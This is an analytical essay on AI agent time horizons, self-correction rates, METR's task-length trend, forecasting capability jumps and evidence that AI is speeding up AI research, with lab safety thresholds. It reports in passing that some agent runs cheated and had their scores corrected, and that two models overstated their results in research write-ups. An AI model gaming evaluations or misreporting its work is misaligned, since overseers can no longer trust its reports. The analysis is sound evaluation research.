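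Tasks of similar length can differ widely in how reliably a model completes them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results from repeated runs on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

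Better reliability then helps much less than the basic formula predicts. If the agent can't solve the always-failed tasks and succeeds half the time on the mixed ones, its overall success rate is 50%. Halving its errors raises success on the mixed tasks to 71%, but its overall rate only to 57%. Halving them again brings the overall rate to 61%, where the formula would give 84%. The third of tasks that the agent always fails may require an ability that more careful work would not supply, such as knowledge of an unfamiliar programming tool. But a task that the agent fails in all six runs may still be solvable, since an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six about half the time.

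Minutes of human time are also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. If AI failed at a constant rate per minute, its success rate would fall throughout the 2-to-30-minute range.

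Length itself can make each step harder. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of multiplications and additions in which every 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In such cases, success falls faster than pⁿ because *p* decreases as *n* increases. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a separate task with the correct starting value, the error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting up a long job may therefore help if someone can check the intermediate result.

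### How often do agents repair their mistakes?

The basic formula treats every error as fatal. If an agent makes errors at a rate *e* and repairs a share *c* of them in time, only the unrepaired errors count, and the 50% horizon becomes about

0.69 / [e(1 − c)].

A gain in self-correction therefore lengthens the horizon most for an agent that is already good at it. With a 2% error rate, raising the share of repaired errors from 0 to 5% adds about two steps to the horizon, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds nearly 350.

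Repair also takes time, and an error can become permanent before the agent notices it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without repair, compared with about 60% if the agent has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step.

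In 2023, researchers found that language models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. Models did better when they had useful feedback or independent questions to check against. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a later comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. If so, accuracy and self-correction are partly substitutes. In the worked example, if the errors left after better planning were harder to fix and self-correction repaired only a quarter of them, the horizon with both improvements would be 92 steps instead of 138.

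More recent studies measure repair while agents work. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 725 of them, typically within two or three steps. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports repair rates for a small model on customer service and other tasks that require tool calls. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) covers longer computer tasks, of more than 60 steps across several applications. The last column of the table applies the formula to an agent that makes errors on 2% of steps:

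| Model | Tasks | Errors repaired | 50% horizon at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 65.9% | 101 steps |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 60.9% | 88 steps |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 45.6% | 63 steps |
| GPT-5 | Web | 32.8% | 51 steps |
| Qwen3-8B | Tool calls | 18.7% | 42 steps |
| Kimi K3 | Long, across applications | 12.0% | 39 steps |

The rates depend at least as much on the kind of error as on the model. Kimi K3 is newer than Kimi K2.5 but has the lowest rate. Its rate was measured on errors from failed runs, and most of those errors were bad decisions rather than slips such as a wrong click. They caused no visible problem for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. Duan and colleagues also counted errors in successful runs, including many that were easy to see and undo.

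Noticing the error seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that in 72% of them, evidence against the mistake appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. They chose only failed runs, so these figures don't show how often agents recover in general. They also cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. Clear error reporting by tools should therefore make self-correction more valuable, which would make the two complements.

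One unrepaired error is often enough to make an agent fail a task. In the data from Duan and colleagues, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Task difficulty may explain part of these differences, because errors are easier to fix on easier tasks.

In the same data, fewer errors and better repair together cut unrepaired errors per run by a factor of about three, from 1.05 to 0.35. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 588 errors in 304 desktop runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 343 in 339, so errors per run fell by a factor of 1.9. The share left unrepaired fell from 54% to 34%, a factor of 1.6. The model that made fewer errors also repaired a larger share of them, contrary to what the comparison with GPT-3.5 would suggest. If every unrepaired error were fatal and the runs were equally long, the newer model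 could handle tasks about three times as long, though neither change alone would have doubled that length.

The two factors multiply by definition, because the number of unrepaired errors is the number of errors times the share left unrepaired. The comparison therefore can't show whether accuracy and self-correction strengthen each other.

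## Do measured task lengths show capabilities compounding?

The length of task that AI agents can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and at a faster rate since about 2024. This growth does not show that the abilities behind it strengthen each other, because independent improvements can produce the same curve. Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

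METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

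An agent then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and software scores each run as a success or a failure. METR also looks for runs in which the agent cheated and corrects their scores. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The fitted value h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 0.25^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only 71 minutes if β is 0.6.

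Repeated runs of the same task add less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. The precision of a horizon therefore depends mostly on the number of different tasks. METR's confidence intervals reflect this because METR calculates them by resampling groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then runs.

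A 12-hour horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon is also measured on tidy tasks. METR rates its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an average of 3.2, with no task above 8.

### The trend since 2019

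In its first paper on the subject, in March 2025, METR estimated that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted those data much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. The horizons of later models grew faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August.

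METR released version 1.1 of the measurements in January 2026, enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Growth since 2023 was again faster than the long-run trend. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before its next major update.

The new suite soon became too easy, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in a progress report that February. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower, a gap equal to more than a year of progress if task length doubles every four months. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements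 above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published results on 20 November 2026 from a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is about 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the length of a "week-long" task is less certain than the lengths of the shorter tasks in earlier suites.

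| Models or suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to March 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Models from 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Models from January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Version 1.1, recent models | about 4 months | 8 times |
| November 2026 suite | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Most of the acceleration had happened by 2025. The last two rows cover different tasks and periods, so the small difference between them is weak evidence that growth is still speeding up.

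Models did worse on the tasks that called for judgment. In one, they designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year before. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The suite contains few such tasks, so it is hard to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

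### The argument from acceleration to complementarity

One could argue from this trend to compounding as follows:

1. Long tasks require several abilities at once, such as planning, memory and self-correction.
2. Developers have improved each of these abilities at a steady rate.
3. If the abilities did not interact, steady improvement in each would make the horizon double at regular intervals.
4. The horizon has been doubling at shorter and shorter intervals.

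The conclusion is that the abilities are complements.

Under the step-success model, cutting errors by the same proportion every year makes the horizon grow exponentially, even when the cuts come from separate improvements that don't affect each other. A simpler version of the argument, which treats exponential growth itself as the sign of compounding, therefore fails. Only a rise in the growth rate could be evidence of an interaction on the logarithmic scale, which is why the full argument needs its fourth premise.

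The first premise is plausible for METR's tasks. A typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the agent has to remember what it has tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. But Zhao points out that the data never include the same task at two lengths. The longer tasks may also require rarer knowledge, so a model could gain a longer horizon by knowing more, without getting better at combining its abilities.

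### Is the acceleration real?

Errors of measurement could produce a false acceleration if they inflated the horizons of the newest models more than those of older ones. A research note that METR published in March 2026 found several that work in this direction. Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting, for example, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The note also tested other reasonable choices:

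| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Fitting other success curves | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in human times | about 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

The newest models are affected most because they are close to the limit of the suite, where the shape of the curve depends more on assumptions than on data. Even results on very easy tasks can distort their horizons. In the note, changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The altered results were better than the real ones, but they made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

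Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, shows a similar problem at the other end of the curve. According to *How to game the METR plot*, it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. The post criticizes people for drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 samples.

Of the problems in its note, METR is least sure about noise in the human times. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without a timed attempt fall within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy list are usually overestimates, so the best models get credit for tasks that are shorter than they appear.

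These errors are too small to explain the acceleration. At one doubling every four months, a model's horizon doubles six times in two years. If the newest model's horizon should be 30% lower and the oldest one's is correct, that removes about half a doubling, leaving 5.5, and the doubling time rises only to 4.4 months. Even a 60% reduction would raise it to only 5.1 months, well short of seven.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar result by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that stronger people worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and bias the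 measured doubling time.

### A stretch of equally difficult tasks

Faster growth in task length also doesn't necessarily mean faster growth in ability. To fit its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of version 1.1 and the results of 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AIs' successes and failures, and estimated from the data how difficulty depends on the time humans take. On all twelve measures they used, their model predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's did.

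The assumption roughly held, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes with task length. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to being able to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones is much harder, though it is also a tenfold increase in length.

Suppose, in an invented example, that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except that the whole stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only one. An AI whose ability rises by one unit every seven months would then have these horizons:

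| Month | Ability | 50% horizon | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | – |
| 7 | 1 | 2 minutes | 2 times |
| 14 | 2 | 30 minutes | 15 times |
| 21 | 3 | 1 hour | 2 times |
| 28 | 4 | 2 hours | 2 times |

Someone looking only at the horizons would see a burst of progress between months 7 and 14, even though the AI kept improving in the same way throughout. The burst would look just like the jump that occurs when an AI gains the last of several complementary abilities.

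The flat stretch probably does not explain the acceleration in METR's data. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes, so models had crossed the stretch by early 2025. Growth should have slowed after that, but it sped up. METR's published figures also seem to contain little of the distortion. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's estimated ability instead of its horizon, and the rescaled plot was almost identical to METR's. METR had assumed a straight line between difficulty and log time, so it had in effect measured ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

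This result is more of a warning about longer tasks. Nobody knows how difficulty rises between tasks that take a person a day and tasks that take a month. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises with length, steady improvement could look like a sudden jump in task length. The acceleration also depends on the scale, just as a removable interaction does. Any rising trend becomes a straight line under some order-preserving change of scale, so the fourth premise holds for log human time but may not hold for ability.

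### Two histories with the same curve

Even if ability itself is improving faster, the trend cannot reveal an interaction, because it depends equally on how fast each ability improved. Let x be an agent's level of planning and y its level of memory, both starting at zero, and suppose that the number of times its horizon has doubled is

D = 0.85x + 0.85y + cxy,

where c is the interaction. In the first history there is no interaction (c = 0), but developers improve both abilities faster and faster, so that after t years x and y both equal t + 0.235t². In the second, both abilities improve at a constant rate, with x and y equal to t, and the interaction is c = 0.4. Either way,

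D = 1.7t + 0.4t².

The doubling time falls from 7 months at the start to 3.6 months after two years, much as in METR's data. An agent that starts with a one-hour horizon reaches 4.3 hours after one year and 32 hours after two. The histories differ only in what would happen to an agent with one ability at its new level and the other at its old level:

| | Both old | New planning only | New memory only | Both new | Interaction |
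|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction, faster improvement | 1 hour | 5.7 hours | 5.7 hours | 32 hours | 0 doublings |
| Interaction, steady improvement | 1 hour | 3.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 32 hours | +1.6 doublings |

METR's trend provides the first and last horizons in each row but neither of the middle ones. New models differ from earlier ones in all their abilities at once, and nobody has varied one ability while holding the others at an earlier level. The argument therefore depends on its second premise, that each ability improved steadily, which there are good reasons to doubt.

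### Other explanations for faster growth

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious alternative explanation. It works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, and suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of setup. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a real acceleration.

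Growth in training compute could have the same effect. If developers spend more on training each year, or devote a larger share of that spending to reinforcement learning, every ability may improve faster without any of them interacting. The evidence for this is mixed. Greenblatt thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. That increase happened, along with several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

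AI may also be speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's early November assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because the published assessment is heavily redacted.

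If the estimate is right, it is evidence of a capability cascade but not of static complementarity, because faster research could improve planning and memory separately, as in the first history.

The choice of tasks matters too, because horizons on real work are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-based extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. As Faisal reports the comparison, the companies' data imply horizons at an 80% success rate of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, while the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Part of the gap may come from how the extrapolations convert scores on a general capability index into task lengths, and part may come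 from employees' requests that were impossible.

Slow growth on real work fits the reinforcement learning explanation better than the complementary abilities one. Planning, memory and self-correction should help at least as much with messy work as with tidy tasks, so if their combination were driving the acceleration, progress should accelerate on both. But the slow growth does not rule out complementarity. Messy work may also require an ability that is still weak, such as judgment, and that weakness could hold back performance even if the other abilities strongly complement each other.

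### An experiment that could settle it

A researcher could measure the missing horizons directly, by running METR's procedure on every combination of the chosen components. For two components, the interaction on log horizon is

I = log₂ H₁₁ − log₂ H₁₀ − log₂ H₀₁ + log₂ H₀₀,

where H is the 50% horizon and the subscripts show which components are on. The result is in doublings, so if I is 1, the two together lengthen the horizon twice as much as their separate effects predict.

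On METR's curve, the log-odds of success on a task of length t are β(ln h − ln t). If all four versions of the agent have the same slope β, the terms with t cancel in the subtraction, so the interaction in log-odds is proportional to the interaction in log horizon on tasks of any length, and the two always have the same sign. In the March 2026 note, a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen tasks best, but adding a component could change the slope. Memory, for instance, might help only on long tasks, which would make the slope shallower. The researcher should therefore also calculate the interaction for the 80% horizon.

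The main difficulty is precision. METR's 95% intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. If the four horizons had independent errors that large, the interval for the interaction would extend by a factor of four, or two doublings, more than the 1.6 doublings in the invented example. Using the same tasks in every condition would lower the factor to about 2.7, if the pairing worked as well as it typically does when researchers compare two models.

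The suite also needs enough tasks shorter and longer than each of the four horizons. Version 1.1 no longer has enough for the best models, so the researcher would have to use a weaker model or the longer tasks of the November suite. METR says one evaluation takes around 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. Testing all four combinations of two components would then take about 4,000 runs, and testing all 16 combinations of four components would take about 16,000.

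Switching one agent's components on and off would show whether they interact at one point in time. To explain the acceleration, the experiment would also have to reproduce the change in abilities between two dates. It could do this by running each module of an agent on either a 2024 model or a 2026 model, as Yang and colleagues did with weak and strong models in CapaBench. Testing the old and new planners with the old and new memory managers would give four results, which would fill in a row of the table of two histories. An interaction well above zero would support the argument from acceleration, at least for abilities that a scaffold can assign to separate modules.

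Nobody seems to have published such an experiment as of early December 2026, though a lab may have run one privately. METR's comparison of scaffolds comes closest, but it swapped whole scaffolds on two models rather than switching individual scaffold components on and off.

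## Could measured interactions warn of a sudden rise in capability?

Measured interactions could show how much an AI's performance would rise if a weak ability improved to match the others, but not when that will happen. Nobody seems to have used them in a forecast yet. To be useful, warnings have to come before the rise, predict its size more accurately than extrapolating the existing trend would, and rarely be false alarms.

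Avoiding false alarms is hard because large jumps are rare. Suppose a developer tests 20 models, two of which come just before a jump. If the test detects 80% of coming jumps and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other models, it will produce 1.6 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones on average. If the developer instead tests ten pairs of components in each model and counts any significant interaction as an alarm, without correcting for the number of tests, about seven of the 18 other models will produce false alarms.

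### What a lagging ability hides

In this invented example, a task needs planning, tool use and judgment about which approach to pursue, and an agent's chance of success is the product of its success rates on the three. Over the past year, its rates on planning and tool use each rose from 60% to 90%, while its rate on judgment stayed at 20%.

| | Judgment at 20% | Judgment at 80% | Gain in points |
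|---|---|---|---|
| **Last year's planning and tool use** | 7.2% | 28.8% | 21.6 |
| **Today's planning and tool use** | 16.2% | 64.8% | 48.6 |

The agent's score rose by 9 points in a year, from 7.2% to 16.2%. A forecaster who expects it to rise by another 9 points will predict 25%, and one who expects it to grow by the same ratio again will predict 36%. If judgment reaches 80% and planning and tool use don't improve, the agent will score 65%.

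Testers can estimate that 65% in advance by supplying the missing ability, for instance by having an expert choose the approach while the agent does everything else. Repeating the test with last year's agent gives the interaction, which is 64.8 − 16.2 − 28.8 + 7.2 = +27 points, or +0.60 in log-odds. Better judgment now adds more than twice as many points as it did a year ago, although this is barely visible in the agent's own score.

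Measured interactions can't predict when the score will rise without a separate record of how fast the lagging ability is improving. If judgment improves by 5 points a year, the score will climb gradually for 12 years, but if a single training run closes the gap, the score will jump.

### Objections and replies

An interaction measured on a weak model may have the opposite sign in a strong one. In Starace's experiment, planning ahead hurt Claude Haiku 4.5 but helped Opus 4.7. Repeating the measurement on every new model only partly solves this, because the sign could change in the same model whose capability jumps. Having an expert supply an ability at a level no model has reached comes closer to testing the future situation, though the expert's help may differ from the judgment a later model would have.

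Noise is a smaller problem for large interactions. An interaction too small to detect with a few hundred tasks would not produce a sudden rise, and about 110 tasks per condition are enough to detect the 27-point interaction in the example.

Testers may also not know which ability lags, though for AI research they have some guidance. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. More recently, Epoch AI divided AI research into over sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The low-rated tasks are natural candidates. Testers can also check their list of abilities by supplying all of them at once. If the agent still fails, the list is probably missing something.

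The most serious objection is that capabilities can complement each other at a given time without making later gains come faster. Showing that one gain speeds up the next requires evidence about the research process.

### Attempts to predict jumps in advance

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models that still score at chance on a task can be used to predict when stronger models will succeed. The researchers gave models extra training on examples of the task. This training let models rise above chance at a smaller scale, and more examples lowered that scale further. The researchers then extrapolated back to zero examples to estimate the scale at which the jump would occur without extra training.

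In some cases, this method correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have made the jump. Like supplying a missing ability, the extra training brings out performance that the ordinary score hides. But the researchers tested the method on benchmarks where larger models had already jumped, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct forecast made before the jump would be.

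Forecasts of agent performance have had mixed results. On SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for simple scaffolds in January 2026 was more than 20 points too low. Their forecast of 87% for the best scaffolds was somewhat too high, given that Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecasters extrapolated the two trends separately and so missed how quickly the gap between the simple and best scaffolds would close.

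It has been hard to forecast task length better than by extending the existing trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a faster trend was first visible in only six data points, and measurements of later models confirmed it. The same post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The measurements Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 show no slowdown so far.

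Some forecasts went beyond what existing tests could check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used a general capability index to predict a time horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos, well beyond what METR could reliably measure at the time.

Claude Mythos Preview is also the best recent candidate for a sudden rise in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses several explanations for the jump. One is that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model, in which case the jump might be temporary. Another is that Anthropic's own benchmarks made the jump look bigger than it was. Neither explanation involves an interaction between abilities, so even if measured interactions had correctly warned of a rise before Mythos, that would not have shown that interactions caused it.

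Forecasters have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic. Redwood Research's earlier *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that research engineering would become about twice as fast by early 2027. That was closer to METR's estimate, though it covered only engineering.

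### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research is the most important test case for feedback, because AI that improves research could help build its own successor. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, and they based the estimate on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

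Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

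An acceleration is evidence of a cascade only if AI caused it. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. The public evidence includes no comparison with a similar company working without AI, so it can't show how much of the acceleration AI caused.

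METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that its redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the details of that analysis are redacted.

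By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

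A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gave a more enthusiastic account, quoting Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab. He described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He may have been counting assistance that was not a significant acceleration by the October report's standard, or later models may have changed the situation. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements.

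### Faster coding and slower research

Measurements of single research activities show larger gains than measurements of overall progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to infer that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output, but some colleagues disagreed. In a METR (2026) survey, whose answers METR saw reasons to doubt, people reported that AI tools made them a median of 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

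Complementarity is one explanation for this pattern. If research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, more labour eventually achieves little without more compute. The table applies the constant-elasticity function from the discussion of combined skills, with equal weights and with compute held fixed:

| ρ | Pace with 8 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
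| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 2.5 times | 32 times |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* rounds the last figure to 30 and quotes researchers at Epoch AI, who knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs complement each other. All three figures in the middle column fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The acceleration observed so far therefore can't show whether research will level off at twice its old pace or could become 32 times as fast.

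Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Strong complementarity between research labour and compute would prevent such rapid progress, even though complementarity between an agent's own abilities could make its performance jump.

### Is research judgment the weakest link?

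AI systems have quickly become better at engineering. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. AI systems have done much worse on tests of open-ended research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had already seen the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

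*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results.

These results fit the idea that judgment lags behind engineering, but they do not establish it, because nobody varied judgment separately. The newer models in Epoch's test came closest to having the missing idea supplied, and they still did not fully succeed, which suggests that ideas were not the only obstacle. Their better results can't be attributed to knowing the method, because they were also different models.

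METR's findings are hard to reconcile with a strict minimum rule, because better coding agents could not have sped up Anthropic's work if weak judgment alone determined the pace of research. But people currently supply much of the judgment, so AI's weak judgment limits what it can do alone more than what it can do with people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If AI judgment becomes good enough to replace people's, autonomous research could improve much faster than present results suggest.

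A test could give agents the central idea of an unpublished paper, the researchers' later decisions, both or neither. If the idea alone brought agents close to the human result, generating ideas would be the main obstacle. If they also needed the later decisions, choosing and interpreting experiments would be another obstacle.

### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish rules for when a model's abilities require extra precautions. For AI research, these rules mostly concern the combined result of a model's abilities rather than how the abilities interact.

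According to Cotra, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in July 2026, sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress that Anthropic observes or expects to be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where AI automation is plausibly the reason. The threshold covers any combination of abilities, including ones nobody thought to test. But if a company waits until it observes the acceleration, the warning comes after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

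The threshold has also been hard to apply. In an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in a private version of the document that the true factor was above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR then judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had.

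A fixed set of tests can also lose its value as a warning. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete tasks were becoming too easy to show further gains. In May, METR (2026) had recommended more leading indicators and objected that Anthropic's February report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

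Google DeepMind comes closer to considering combinations of capabilities. In November 2025, it explained that it had separate critical levels for accelerating AI research and for automating it, because the two abilities would probably appear together but each could increase some risks by itself. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither level as reached.

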